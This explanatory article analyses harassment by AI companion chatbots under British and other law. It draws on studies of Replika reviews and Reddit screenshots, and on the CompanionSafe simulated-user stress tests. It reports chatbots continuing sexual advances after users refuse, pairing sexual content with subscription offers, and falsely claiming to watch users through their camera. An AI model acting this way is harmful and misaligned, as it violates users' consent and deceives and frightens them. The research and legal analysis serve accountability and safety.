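# Harassment by AI systems: how to judge a complaint and who is responsible

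## What harassment means in law, and who stands behind an AI system

Harassment by an AI system is unwanted conduct, such as sexual messages, threats or public attacks, that comes from a chatbot or other AI program rather than directly from a human. Much of the evidence so far concerns companion chatbots, which companies sell as a friend, partner or confidant and build for continuing personal conversation. Most reports of sexual harassment by a chatbot are about one of them, Replika, as McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026) note in *Invisible No More*, a British study of chatbots and violence against women and girls. Replika's maker, Luka, lets users choose the chatbot's role, such as friend, mentor, sibling or romantic partner.

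*AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) collects app-store reviews from people who had chosen a non-romantic setting and received romantic content anyway. One had wanted a friend and was sent "romantic selfies" while upset about a boyfriend. Others wrote that sexual advances continued after they had typed "no" and "stop", or after they had repeatedly downvoted the replies, which is the app's method for marking an answer as bad. In a typical complaint, combined from these reviews, a user sets the chatbot to "friend", it makes sexual advances, the user types "stop", and the advances continue.

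That complaint raises the questions of whether the messages were harassment and who is responsible for them. When a person sends the messages, the second question hardly comes up, because the sender is the person to sue. With a chatbot, answering one question may not settle the other. The messages might meet every part of a legal definition of harassment except that no person sent them. Or a company might plainly control the chatbot, but the messages fall short of what the law forbids.

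### Several wrongs with one name

Namvarpour and colleagues defined online sexual harassment, for sorting their reviews, as any unwelcome sexual behaviour on a digital platform that leaves a person feeling offended, humiliated or intimidated. This definition is close to everyday usage and sensible for research, but it is not a legal test. In law, "harassment" covers several wrongs, and the same messages can amount to one but not another.

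- Discrimination law: under section 26 of Britain's Equality Act 2010, a person harasses another by unwanted conduct that is sexual, or that relates to a protected characteristic (a trait such as sex, race or disability), if it has "the purpose or effect" of violating the other's dignity or creating a hostile or degrading environment.
- Anti-harassment statutes: under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, nobody in England and Wales may pursue a course of conduct that amounts to harassment of another and that he or she "knows or ought to know" amounts to it.
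- Crimes: the American federal stalking offence, in section 2261A of Title 18 of the United States Code, requires an intent to kill, injure, harass or intimidate, or to place someone under surveillance for one of those ends.
- Torts, meaning civil wrongs for which a court can award damages: a claimant who alleges intentional infliction of emotional distress must show intentional or reckless conduct, "extreme and outrageous" in character, that caused severe distress, according to LSU Law's *Elements of Intentional Infliction of Emotional Distress*.

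These headings overlap. A breach of the 1997 Act, for example, is both a criminal offence and a ground for a civil claim.

For a complaint about a machine, the important difference between these laws is the state of mind they require. The Equality Act contains an effect test, under which conduct can be harassment because of what it did to the target, whatever anyone intended. EU law uses the same words, "purpose or effect", in its directive on equal treatment at work and in Council Directive 2004/113/EC on goods and services. The other three examples contain a fault test, under which the responsible person must also have intended the harassment, known of it, been reckless about it or had reason to know of it. Fault tests vary a good deal in strictness. Under the 1997 Act it is enough that a reasonable person with the same information would have recognised the conduct as harassment, whereas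 an American prosecutor has to prove actual intent.

Under an effect test, a court must also consider the circumstances and whether it was reasonable for the conduct to have that effect, so not every offended user is a victim of harassment. Discrimination law also applies only in certain settings, including work and the provision of services. Still, an effect test has an obvious advantage in a chatbot case, because the court does not have to ask what the chatbot intended or knew. McGlynn and colleagues point out that this question makes little sense given how such programs function.

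The court does not have to find intent under this test, but it must still identify a person who did the harassing, because section 26 opens with the words "A person (A) harasses another (B)".

### The people around the system

Five roles matter when looking for A, and for B.

- The developer trains the model or builds the AI product.
- The deployer puts the system to use towards its customers, its staff or the public.
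- The operator configures and runs a particular bot or agent and gives it its instructions. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as posting or sending email, with little human direction at each step.)
- The user talks to the system or sets it a task.
- The target receives the unwanted conduct, or is the subject of it.

In the Replika complaints, the user is also the target. But an AI agent can also post an attack on someone who has never used it. Recital 13 of the AI Act, the EU's main statute on artificial intelligence, acknowledges that the use of a system may affect people other than its deployer.

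Some of these words refer to different people in different statutes. The AI Act's nearest word for a developer is "provider", which under Article 3 includes a company that has someone else develop a system and then markets it under its own name. The same article excludes personal, non-professional activity from its definition of "deployer", so a hobbyist who runs a bot for fun is not a deployer under the Act, though he is the bot's operator in the sense above. In California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, "operator" means the person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state. This is usually a company, and in the terms above it is a deployer.

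One company can hold several roles at once. Luka builds Replika, offers it to the public through its own app and decides how it is set up, so it is the developer, the deployer and, for most purposes, the operator. The user contributes little to the setup beyond choosing from a menu. Namvarpour and colleagues report that from June 2020 until about January 2021, Replika also drew on GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained. A complaint about a message from those months would have had two developers to consider, OpenAI for the model and Luka for the product.

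At the other extreme, four different parties can each hold one role. McGlynn and colleagues describe an American stalking case in which a woman's former friend used platforms such as JanitorAI, where people design their own chatbots, to create bots that impersonated her. The bots talked with strangers about sex and gave out details of her life. One was programmed to suggest "Why don't you come over?", and men pulled into her driveway. The platform company was the deployer, the former friend was the operator, the strangers were users, and the woman, who took no part in any of the conversations, was the target.

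That case also differs from the opening complaint because a person wanted the harassment to happen and used the program to carry it out. Replika's users describe system-initiated harassment, meaning conduct that the AI system begins, or continues after a refusal, without any user asking for it. McGlynn and colleagues call this "chatbot-driven" abuse. They chose "driven" to describe the act without assigning responsibility for it, and they insist that the label does not excuse developers.

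How widely responsibility is spread depends largely on how the chatbot reaches people. When a developer runs its own app, responsibility is fairly concentrated. When one company's chatbot is built into another's platform, two sets of policies apply. Responsibility is spread most widely when outsiders connect to a model through a programming interface, or download it and run it themselves, since they can then weaken or remove the developer's safeguards. For example, someone might write a character on one site and share it on Reddit, where a stranger finds it and runs it with a third party's software. Each of them contributes to the character's output without writing it.

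### How a model comes to send a message nobody wrote

A language model is a program that continues text. It calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Usually, nobody at the company writes the reply or sees it before the user does. Explaining an unwelcome message therefore requires explaining why the model had become likely to produce those words.

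A model gets its probabilities from its training data, which are very large quantities of text, much of it from the internet. McGlynn and colleagues observe that such text contains misogynistic language and coercive relationships, which developers have to filter for. If the training data contain a lot of flirtation, the model can easily turn a warm conversation flirtatious.

Developers then tune the model. People rate its replies, and further training makes replies like the highly rated ones more likely. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, wrote that by August 2021 Replika ran on an in-house version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, which Luka had tuned on user feedback. Luka concedes that its feedback system "can cause the model to prioritize likability over accuracy". If enough users reward flirting, the tuned model will flirt even with people who hate it, and one person's downvotes will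 count for little against everyone else's approval. This is an inference about Replika that Luka has not confirmed, but it would explain why the reviewers who downvoted saw no change. One reviewer had a similar theory, that if the AI learns from its conversations, people have turned it into "a big pervert".

In many products, a chatbot's persona is a passage of text that the software places before the conversation to describe who the chatbot is supposed to be. A setting such as "friend" may be no more than this text. It makes some replies more likely and others less likely, but by itself it rules none out, so a user can't rely on it to prevent unwanted replies. On platforms built around characters, people exchange personas as "character cards", portable files that specify a character's personality, style of talking and attitude to relationships.

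An operator's instructions enter by the same route, and they can loosen or tighten the limits on a model's behaviour. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, prohibits gratuitous abuse and harassment of individuals "unless explicitly instructed to do so". McGlynn and colleagues worry that roleplay could count as such an instruction.

Finally, the conversation itself, or as much of it as the system retains, feeds into the next reply. Intimacy earlier in a chat makes further intimacy more probable. The word "stop" is part of that input too, but it works only if training has made backing off the most likely continuation or if separate software catches it. McGlynn and colleagues searched Luka's and OpenAI's public documentation for a mechanism that detects when a user is withdrawing consent, and found none. Replika's filter sorts messages into safe, unsafe,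 romantic, insult and self-harm, none of which fits a refusal. Luka has reported that its safety tuning "worked reasonably well in short contexts", but this is not very reassuring because the product is designed for long ones.

Such messages result partly from decisions people made. Luka gave Replika's avatars the ability to send selfies around September 2022, and some reviewers reported blurred sexual pictures followed by an offer of a paid subscription, a sequence that somebody designed. When Luka later restricted erotic roleplay, complaints of sexual harassment fell significantly. The timing does not prove that the restriction caused the drop, but it suggests that the company had considerable control over how often such messages went out, regardless of who or what wrote them.

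### No AI system is a defendant

A person harassed by a chatbot cannot sue it, however independently it seems to behave, because neither Britain, the United States nor the European Union treats an AI system as a person in law. This is least controversial in England. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that studies how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on liability for AI harms. According to *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, by the law firm Freshfields (2026), the taskforce starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality, so responsibility must fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy and use them. The statement does not bind any court, though judges have often cited the group's earlier ones, according to Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*. It covers only private law and harms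 that nobody inflicted deliberately, as its drafters, Lavy, Munden and colleagues, explain in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Under the EU's AI Act, too, only human beings, companies, public authorities and other bodies can be providers or deployers.

Every claim needs attribution, the legal step of treating what a machine did as the conduct of a particular person or company. This is sometimes easy. If an employee has an AI tool draft a letter, reads it and sends it, the harassing letter is the employee's conduct, and the employer may be vicariously liable, meaning liable for someone else's wrong. The English solicitors Wrigleys (2025), in *Will employers be liable for harassment by an AI tool*, see no difficulty in that case. They see a serious difficulty where a chatbot writes to a member of staff with no human in between, because the Equality Act presupposes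 conduct by a person, and they doubt that anyone counts as that person under the Act as it now stands. McGlynn and colleagues are more hopeful, and treat the Act as a possible route to redress for harassment by a chatbot. The two sources largely agree on what harassment is, but differ over whether a company can be the "person" who did it.

### The order of the steps

A complaint of this kind is easiest to judge in four steps.

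1. Establish what the system did: the messages, what led up to them, whether anyone asked for them, and whether the target refused.
2. Pick the legal wrong and see whether the conduct meets its test.
3. Decide whose conduct it was.
4. Work out what that party owed the target, and whether it did enough to prevent the harm.

A court can follow this order when it applies an effect test, because it can assess the effect of a message before it knows who must answer for it. Under a fault test, it has to take the second and third steps together, because it can't decide what the responsible person knew without first deciding who that person is. For the user who chose "friend", the responsible party is easy to identify, because Luka held nearly every role. Under the Equality Act, the argument would then be about whether the chatbot's advances count as Luka's conduct. Under the 1997 Act, it would also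 be about what Luka knew, or should have known, from the many downvotes.

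## Establishing what the system did: complaints, screenshots and logs

In the case of the user who chose "friend" and typed "stop", the first step is to find out who made the conversation sexual, what the chatbot sent after the refusal, and which records prove it. The order of events matters because a flirtatious reply is not obviously unwanted when the user has been flirting too, but it is once the user has clearly said "no".

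A court can also ask a human sender for an explanation, but asking a chatbot is nearly useless because it will produce a plausible answer whether or not the answer is true. Some Replika users received messages claiming that the chatbot was watching them through their camera, and one came to believe that staff in India were doing so. Namvarpour and colleagues attribute such claims to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent statements with no basis in fact. Such a message is no evidence that anybody was watching, though it is good evidence that the user received something frightening. The case therefore has to rest on the text, its timing and the settings in force.

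### What 800 complaints contain

Namvarpour and colleagues began with 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika, posted on the U.S. Google Play Store between September 2017 and October 2023. They narrowed these down in four steps.

1. They dropped reviews shorter than six tokens (words or word fragments), which gave too little context, and longer than 68, which cost too much to process. This removed 51,730 reviews.
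2. Software that classifies the mood of a text picked out the negative reviews, of which there were 35,105.
3. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, flagged 1,040 of those as complaints of sexual harassment.
4. Human annotators read all 1,040 and rejected 240, which left 800.

The researchers then sorted the 800 reviews by what the reviewer described. A review could fall into more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

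| What the review described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual behaviour that persisted despite objections | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted photos, sent or requested | 106 | 13.2% |
| Sexual content leading to a paywall | 93 | 11.6% |
| Safety controls that failed | 85 | 10.6% |
| Sexual content very early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
| Disturbing roleplay | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too vague to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

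The first row is the most useful for a legal complaint, because many of these reviewers reported their own refusal as well as the chatbot's conduct. One told Replika that they were in a relationship and got a reply about being tied up. The reviews about failed controls are nearly as useful, since choosing a setting is also a way of refusing. One person picked "brother" so that the chatbot wouldn't flirt, and it flirted anyway. Choosing a romantic setting doesn't mean agreeing to everything that might happen in a romance, and one person who had paid for the "romantic partner" setting complained of being assaulted in roleplay.

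In 21 reviews the writers identified themselves as minors, and one of them was still at elementary school.

About four in ten of these reviewers (last row) were upset enough to write in public, but wrote too little for a reader to tell how the incident unfolded. A complaint with as little detail may be just as hard to judge. Among the 483 reviewers who gave enough detail, about 37% described persistence.

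### Why 800 is not a rate of harassment

The 800 complaints make up about 0.5% of all the reviews and 2.3% of the negative ones. Neither figure measures the risk of being harassed by Replika, because both are shares of reviews, not of users or conversations. Replika had more than 10 million registered users by October 2024, and most of them can't have written a review in this sample. Angry users are probably more likely than contented ones to post a review, which would make harassment look more common than it is. Embarrassed users may delete the app and tell nobody, which would make it look rarer. Nobody has measured either effect.

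The filtering also introduced errors. People read every flagged review, so they could catch the model's false alarms, but nobody checked the other 34,065 negative reviews by hand for complaints it had missed. The researchers compared the model with human annotators on 500 reviews and got an agreement score of about 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But if those 500 were typical, only about a dozen concerned harassment, too few to estimate how often the model misses a case.

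The earlier steps also lost complaints. They excluded long reviews to limit costs, but those are where people would have told the full story. The mood filter would have removed a cheerful review that mentioned unwanted flirting in passing. So 800 is probably an undercount of the complaints in the reviews, and it doesn't measure the share of users affected.

In the Drexel University study, 22% of the 800 reviews selected because they complained of sexual harassment described a persistent disregard for the user's boundaries. That is about 0.1% of all the reviews. The university's press release about the study, *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, wrongly reports the figure as "22% of users".

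If the user who typed "stop" can prove what followed, the complaint doesn't depend on how common the problem is. The 800 reviews still help, because they make that user's account more believable and suggest that Luka had plenty of opportunity to hear about the problem.

### Matching complaints to product changes

Namvarpour and colleagues also calculated the share of each month's reviews that contained complaints of sexual harassment, and compared the results with changes to the product.

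| Date | Change to Replika | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | GPT-2 starts generating replies | Increase as generated text replaces scripted text |
| June 2020 | Early access to GPT-3 | Increase continues |
| About January 2021 | Use of GPT-3 ends | No specific change reported |
| August 2021 | In-house version of GPT-2, tuned on user feedback, in use by now | Rise, possibly linked to the new model |
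| September 2022 | Avatars can send selfies; erotic ones from female avatars only | Surge |
| December 2022 | Male avatars can send erotic selfies too | Peak, at 2.97% of the month's reviews |
| Early 2023 | Luka restricts erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority intervenes | Significant fall |

The paper's timeline puts the peak in December 2022. The text dates it to December 2023, but that must be a mistake, because the data end in October 2023.

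The surge peaked just before the media took up the story, which is evidence against the idea that press coverage prompted people to post reviews about harassment. But the timing doesn't show that the selfies caused the surge, because Replika's user base was also changing and a monthly percentage can't separate the two effects.

For a single complaint, the timeline mainly shows how much depends on the date. Identical messages from November 2020 and November 2022 came from different models, in a product with different features. Complaints about photos were especially common in version 10.5 of the app. Someone who can't say when an incident happened, or in which version, will struggle to connect it to any decision the company made.

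### What screenshots add

A screenshot at least shows the words exchanged, whereas a review is written from memory, often in anger. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, gathered six years of posts, up to March 2023, from r/replika, the largest Reddit forum for Replika's users. Software extracted the text from the screenshots and identified the speakers by position, with Replika on the left and the user on the right. This produced 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users.

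Two researchers drew up 13 categories of harmful behaviour and coded 2,000 excerpts by hand. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, coded the rest. Altogether they coded 10,371 excerpts as harmful, or 29.3%. The researchers had found harm in only 454 of their 2,000, or 22.7%. They had picked the 2,000 at random, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The model probably applied the categories more broadly than the researchers did.

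The largest group, "harassment and violence", accounts for 34.3% of the harmful instances. The group combines three rather different things, so this figure is not the share of instances in which the user was harassed.

- Sexual misconduct makes up 16.3% of all harmful instances.
- Antisocial behaviour makes up 10%. In one example, Replika proposed robbing a bank for fun.
- Physical aggression makes up 8%. In one example, a user asked whether it was all right to hit a brother with a belt, and Replika had no objection.

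The replies about the bank robbery and the belt are alarming, but neither harasses the person reading it. The definition of sexual misconduct centres on advances to which the user responded with discomfort, a refusal or a request to stop. That is close to the legal idea of unwanted conduct, so the figure for that category, 16.3%, is a much better guide to harassment than 34.3%. It is still inexact, because the category also covers sexual conversations involving minors and replies that make light of unethical sexual practices, whatever the user felt about them. Some harassment is also classed as verbal abuse (6.4%), such as telling a user "You're a failure".

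The 1,678 instances of sexual misconduct are about 4.7% of all the excerpts. Like the figures from the reviews, this percentage does not measure how often the chatbot harasses users, because people post the conversations they find funny, touching or appalling. Some members of r/replika also provoked the chatbot deliberately. In one popular challenge, they handed it a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do.

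A screenshot is also limited as evidence because the person who took it chose where it starts. If the image opens with a sexual advance, it can't show whether the user had asked for one ten messages earlier. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their excerpts may lack the full context, and a company defending a claim would make the same point.

### Who started it

Zhang and colleagues distinguished the chatbot's contribution from the user's by asking who initiated the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot was involved. They used the answers to define four roles for the chatbot.

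| | AI directly involved | AI indirectly involved |
|---|---|---|
| AI began it | **Perpetrator**: it insults the user or makes unwanted sexual remarks | **Instigator**: it brings up drugs or self-harm and makes them sound appealing |
| User began it | **Facilitator**: a user wants to drink heavily, and it offers to help | **Enabler**: a user talks of jumping off a building, and it cheers them on |

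Harassment of the user falls mostly in the perpetrator category, but one conversation can move between categories. In one excerpt, a user started a roleplay by falling to the ground, and Replika's character responded by shooting the user's character in the head and violating the corpse. The user had started the roleplay but had not introduced the violence. Zhang and colleagues sensibly classify the AI as the perpetrator in this case.

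The same problem arises when a user starts an erotic scene and then types "stop". Anything sexual the chatbot sends after that is system-initiated harassment, but the complaint looks weak if the only question is who initiated the conversation. It therefore makes sense to ask again after every refusal who initiated what followed.

McGlynn and colleagues instead classify abuse involving chatbots by the role the chatbot plays. They designed the scheme for violence against women and girls, but expect it to be useful for other harms.

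- Chatbot-driven abuse: the system-initiated kind, such as Replika's unwanted advances.
- Chatbot-enabled abuse: a user wants to stalk, groom or harass somebody, and the chatbot supplies advice, tools or encouragement.
- Chatbot-simulated abuse: the user and the chatbot act out abuse, such as rape or incest, in a roleplay.
- Chatbot-normalising abuse: the chatbot's replies excuse abuse or make light of it.

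"Enable" has a different meaning in each of the two vocabularies. "Chatbot-enabled" abuse is closest to what Zhang and colleagues call facilitating. Their "enabler", which endorses or tolerates what the user is doing, is closer to "chatbot-normalising".

McGlynn and colleagues accept that their types overlap, and the facts tend to be hardest to establish in cases that fit more than one type. When X users asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to put real women in bikinis, it sometimes returned a nude image or added sexual details that nobody had requested. The user began the abuse and the chatbot made it worse, but the woman pictured normally sees only the resulting image. She also needs the user's instruction to show what each of them contributed.

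They also point out that sexual harassment by chatbots often targets men, because most companion-app users are men. The typical case may well be a female-presenting chatbot harassing a male user.

### How common is it, and does it still happen?

Nobody knows how common such conduct is, and until recently few people had tried to find out. McGlynn and colleagues searched for research on chatbots and violence against women and girls up to the end of January 2026. They found 2,345 studies, but only 12 academic studies and four reports from outside academia addressed the subject. The search terms were very broad, so many of the results were about other topics, such as bias in training data or people swearing at Alexa. Of the 12 academic studies, six concern Replika, nine use data from 2023 or earlier, and only five had been peer reviewed.

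Some complaints in recent research on newer products closely resemble earlier ones. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' posts about companion chatbots, some posters described bots that kept making advances and physically restrained the user's character after the user had tried to stop. A participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) complained that her companion "turns every topic into something sexual". The companion also accused her of being unfaithful and repeatedly made her explain herself. In *Technically Love* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts about romance with AI, 665 posts (20.2%) concerned risky or undesired behaviour by the chatbot. Many of these, but not all, reported unsolicited or exaggerated sexual advances.

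*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), which also draws on Reddit, found a small community of users who were surprised or annoyed by how readily chatbots turned sexual. Far more users were frustrated that the chatbots weren't sexual enough, which is a reason not to assume that most users feel harassed. The minority's complaints are still just as credible, and the demand for more sexual chatbots may partly explain them if other companies tune their chatbots on user feedback, as Luka does.

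All of this still relies on people choosing to speak up. Researchers can avoid that problem by using the products themselves. For *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues followed a script through five popular companion apps in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They recorded 32 instances of objectification or erotica, 24 of them from Linky and none from Replika. The Replika result is weak evidence that the app has changed since 2023, because short sessions on a new account would miss anything that takes weeks to develop.

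Linky sent many unsolicited messages, some sexually explicit, including an offer of nudes. The app also lets users message one another, and Rauh and colleagues could not always tell whether a message came from a person or an AI character. If they couldn't tell while looking for such messages, an ordinary user would have little chance of doing so. A complaint about such a message therefore has to establish that an AI system sent it.

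Other researchers use simulated users, meaning AI models that play the human side of the conversation. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) does this with companion apps, using personas that represent high-risk groups. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*, tested ten underlying models instead of finished apps, across 1,300 scenarios. In each scenario, one model was instructed to play a user and push for a particular kind of harm, the model under test played the companion without any information about the test, and a third judged the result.

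On average, the companion behaved unsafely in 9.8% of single-turn conversations and 28.1% of seven-turn ones. Models differed widely at seven turns, with a rate of 5.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 57.9% for Qwen3-32B, an older open model.

These figures are not rates of harassment either, because the tests cover 13 kinds of harm, including misinformation and self-harm, and the simulated user was trying to cause the failure. A model that fails under pressure may never make an advance on its own. The tests do show how much a short record can miss. Of the seven-turn conversations that went wrong, 83.6% began with a harmless first reply, and Liao and colleagues found that 15.9% went wrong only at the sixth or seventh turn. Relationships with companion chatbots run to far more than seven turns.

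This evidence most likely means that unwanted sexual conduct by companion chatbots is a recurring problem on several products, not just a fault of Replika in 2022. The number of users affected is unknown. Companies are best placed to count them if they keep the conversations, because their logs would include users who never posted about it.

### What to preserve

A target usually has screenshots, while the company may have the full conversation, the exact times, the model version, the hidden text that defined the persona and a record of what its filters did. It is worth writing to the company early to identify the account and dates and ask it to keep these records. In Britain and the EU, data protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. That should normally cover their own chats, though perhaps not the technical settings behind them.

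The target should save the following before deleting the app or changing anything in it:

- The whole conversation, from well before the first unwanted message until after the last one, with dates and times. An export is best if the app offers one. Otherwise a continuous screen recording is harder to dismiss than a few cropped images.
- Every refusal, and what came next. Downvotes, reports and changes of setting count as well as "no" and "stop", but they may leave no trace in the chat, so they need their own screenshots.
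- The settings page, showing the relationship type, any description of the character and the age on the account. If another user created the character, its public profile matters too.
- The app version, the type of device and whether the account was free or paid.
- The original wording of each message. Some products let users edit the chatbot's replies, and one of the teenagers in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* did this to get rid of unwanted advances. That is an understandable thing to do, but it overwrites the evidence.
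- Images, including blurred ones, together with any offer of a subscription that followed. The order should be visible, because it may show that the advance was part of a sales process.
- Notifications that arrived while the app was closed. They are some of the best evidence of who started a conversation.
- Anything that shows whether the sender was an AI character or a person.
- For a public post or image, the web address, the account name, the time and, if possible, the instruction that produced it.
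- Complaints to the company and its replies, including automatic ones.
- Dated notes of how the messages affected the target and whom they told at the time. Under an effect test this is part of the case, and it is very hard to reconstruct a year later.

Sexual images that appear to show a child are an exception, because keeping or forwarding them can be a crime even when a computer generated them. The target should report them to the police and not make copies.

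## Applying tests that look at effect

For the user who chose "friend" and typed "stop", an effect test is the natural place to start, because nobody has to work out what the chatbot meant. Britain's effect test is in section 26 of the Equality Act 2010, which defines three forms of harassment:

- Harassment related to a protected characteristic, meaning age, disability, gender reassignment, race, religion or belief, sex or sexual orientation.
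- Sexual harassment, meaning unwanted conduct of a sexual nature.
- Less favourable treatment of someone because they rejected or gave in to unwanted conduct that was sexual, or that related to sex or gender reassignment.

All three use a "purpose or effect" test, which conduct can meet either by violating dignity or by creating an "intimidating, hostile, degrading, humiliating or offensive environment".

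The user is complaining of sexual harassment, so they do not have to connect the messages with their own sex or any other characteristic. A claim of less favourable treatment would be harder. If an app cut back someone's features after they turned down its advances, a court would have to consider the reason for the cut as well as its effect.

### What the user has to show

Most of the practical guidance on these words comes from the *Draft Code of Practice for services, public functions and associations* (2026) by Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC). The code took effect on 5 August 2026, as Business Wales announced in *Services Code of Practice comes into force*. Its final text is the same as the draft, according to the law firm DWF's *EHRC Code of Practice for service providers* (2026). The code can't change the law, but courts must consider any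 part of it that seems relevant.

Conduct is "unwanted" if it is unwelcome to the person subjected to it. That person need not have objected, although a court may ask whether they did. In the EHRC's example, two shop assistants comment loudly on a customer's breasts, and she shouldn't have to tell them that she minds. Messages in an online chat count as conduct, and a failure to act can also count if it relates to a protected characteristic.

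For conduct that isn't sexual, the link to a protected characteristic can be fairly loose. In one EHRC example, a hairdresser is rude to everybody. His remarks about customers' jobs, weight and height are unlikely to be unlawful, but a remark about where someone comes from could relate to race, even though he insults all his customers. The target doesn't need to have the protected characteristic. When the words themselves don't show a link, it sometimes depends on the harasser's motive, as in the EHRC's example of a library manager who dismisses a complaint of sexual advances because a man made it. A chatbot has no motive to examine, so the link would have to come from what it wrote or from a pattern in how it treated different users.

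"Purpose or effect" means either is enough. The standard authority is the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Richmond Pharmacology v. Dhaliwal* (2009), decided under an earlier race relations statute with similar wording. Miss Dhaliwal was leaving a clinical trials company when its founder, Dr Ulrike Lorch, remarked that they would probably bump into each other in future, "unless you are married off in India". The employment tribunal accepted that Lorch had not meant the remark to be racially offensive, but found that it had that effect and that it was reasonable for Dhaliwal to be offended, as the trade union solicitors Thompsons explain in *Richmond Pharmacology v Dhaliwal*. It awarded her £1,000, as Out-Law News reported. The appeal tribunal upheld the decision.

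Section 26(4) prevents a claim from succeeding merely because the target feels harassed. A court must take into account the target's perception, the other circumstances, and whether it is reasonable for the conduct to have the effect. In Pemberton v Inwood (2018), the Court of Appeal explained that a claim based on effect fails if the target did not feel that the conduct violated their dignity or created a hostile environment. It also fails if they did feel that way but it was not reasonable to regard the conduct as having that effect.

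Jeremy Pemberton was a Church of England priest who had married his male partner. A bishop refused him the licence he needed to work as a hospital chaplain. His harassment claim failed, partly because the court did not think it reasonable for him to treat the refusal as a violation of his dignity when the Church was applying rules he knew about, in a way the Act permitted.

The threshold is also meant to be high. In Grant v HM Land Registry, Lord Justice Elias warned that tribunals "must not cheapen the significance of these words", because they stop trivial acts that cause minor upset from counting as harassment (quoted in Old Square Chambers, 2020). The EHRC adds that a court is unlikely to find for someone it considers hypersensitive.

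Intent still counts as evidence under this test. According to the EHRC, conduct obviously meant to offend is much more likely to have the required effect. A chatbot company could therefore argue that nobody meant any harm and the user knew it. That is a fair point, but Lorch's company lost even though she meant no racial offence either.

### When the Act reaches an app

A business's harassment of its customers comes under section 29 of the Act (in Part 3, on services and public functions), which forbids a service provider to harass anyone who asks for or uses its service. The service can be free, and the EHRC's code treats apps like other services, so a companion chatbot open to the public should qualify. The protection has some significant gaps, though.

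- People who don't use the service: the woman whose former friend built bots to impersonate her was not a customer of the platform and had not asked to be one. Section 29 doesn't protect her from the platform.
- Religion and sexual orientation: neither counts for harassment by a service provider. A gay user whom a chatbot abuses for being gay may have a claim for direct discrimination, but for that he has to show that it treated him worse than it treats, or would treat, other users.
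- Companies in Europe: the Act does not apply to online services from a company established in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), even for things that happen in Britain.
- Work: a separate part of the Act applies to employment, and there religion and sexual orientation do count.

The EHRC's code is inconsistent about children. One paragraph implies that service providers can't be liable for harassing anyone under 18, but others limit this exception to harassment related to age. The official notes to Part 3 support the narrower reading, as does the EHRC's example of a shop worker who mocks a teenage boy for being trans. That reading is very probably right, which matters here because some of the Replika reviewers said they were minors.

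Luka is an American company, so the exemption for European companies doesn't help it, but courts presume that British statutes do not apply abroad unless Parliament has provided otherwise. A court would have to decide whether a message counts as conduct in Great Britain if a server in another country generated it and the user read it on a phone in Leeds. The user can reasonably argue that it does, because Luka was delivering the service in Leeds. The EHRC's code leaves such questions to the courts.

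The Act also has exceptions for online companies that merely transmit, cache or host material. These probably wouldn't help Luka. Discussing similar exemptions in criminal law, McGlynn and colleagues argue that a company whose chatbot creates the harmful material is not a mere host.

### The "friend" complaint under section 26

Suppose that the Act applies and that the messages count as Luka's conduct. The rest of the complaint is then quite strong.

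The advances were unwanted, since the user had chosen a setting that excluded romance and then typed "stop", which is more than the law requires. The messages were also sexual, because the EHRC lists sexual advances and the display of erotic images among its examples of sexual conduct.

To prove the effect, the user has to show that they felt degraded, humiliated or similar. The dated notes help to show this. Someone who posted the exchange on Reddit as a joke would struggle to do so. McGlynn and colleagues think a digital environment can count as an "environment" under the Act. That seems right, since the EHRC gives the example of jokes in a club's instant messaging group. In any case, the user can rely on the violation of their dignity alone.

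The EHRC considers several circumstances relevant, including the target's mental health, whether the service provider is in a position of trust, and whether the two have a regular and continuing relationship. It has in mind places like hospitals and care homes, but these factors also apply well to a product sold as a confidant and built to keep people talking for months.

Luka's best reply would be that the user could have closed the app. A worker with an abusive manager may not be able to afford to quit, but a user can delete Replika in a few seconds. A court would give this some weight, particularly if the user had carried on for weeks. The reply is incomplete, though, because the Act protects shoppers even though they can usually leave the shop. The user may also have paid for a subscription or become attached to the chatbot, which the product is designed to encourage.

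The last question is whether it was reasonable for the messages to have that effect. In 177 of the Replika reviews, users describe the same persistence after an objection. When that many people independently make much the same complaint, it is hard to dismiss one of them as hypersensitive.

### Changing one fact at a time

If the user had picked the romantic setting, they would have asked for some flirtation, and a complaint about the first affectionate message would fail. Pemberton supports this, because the chatbot would only be following a rule that the user knew about and had chosen. But the EHRC points out that conduct someone once welcomed can become unwanted, as when two people's sexual relationship has ended. After saying "stop", the user in romantic mode is in nearly the same position as the one who chose "friend". Some content would be unwanted even without a refusal, since few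 people would take "romantic partner" to include a roleplayed assault.

Luka couldn't avoid the Act through a waiver in its terms of service, because contract terms that exclude or limit the Act's protection are unenforceable. A clause warning of sexual content might still be evidence of what the user expected, but probably weak evidence, because few people read such terms.

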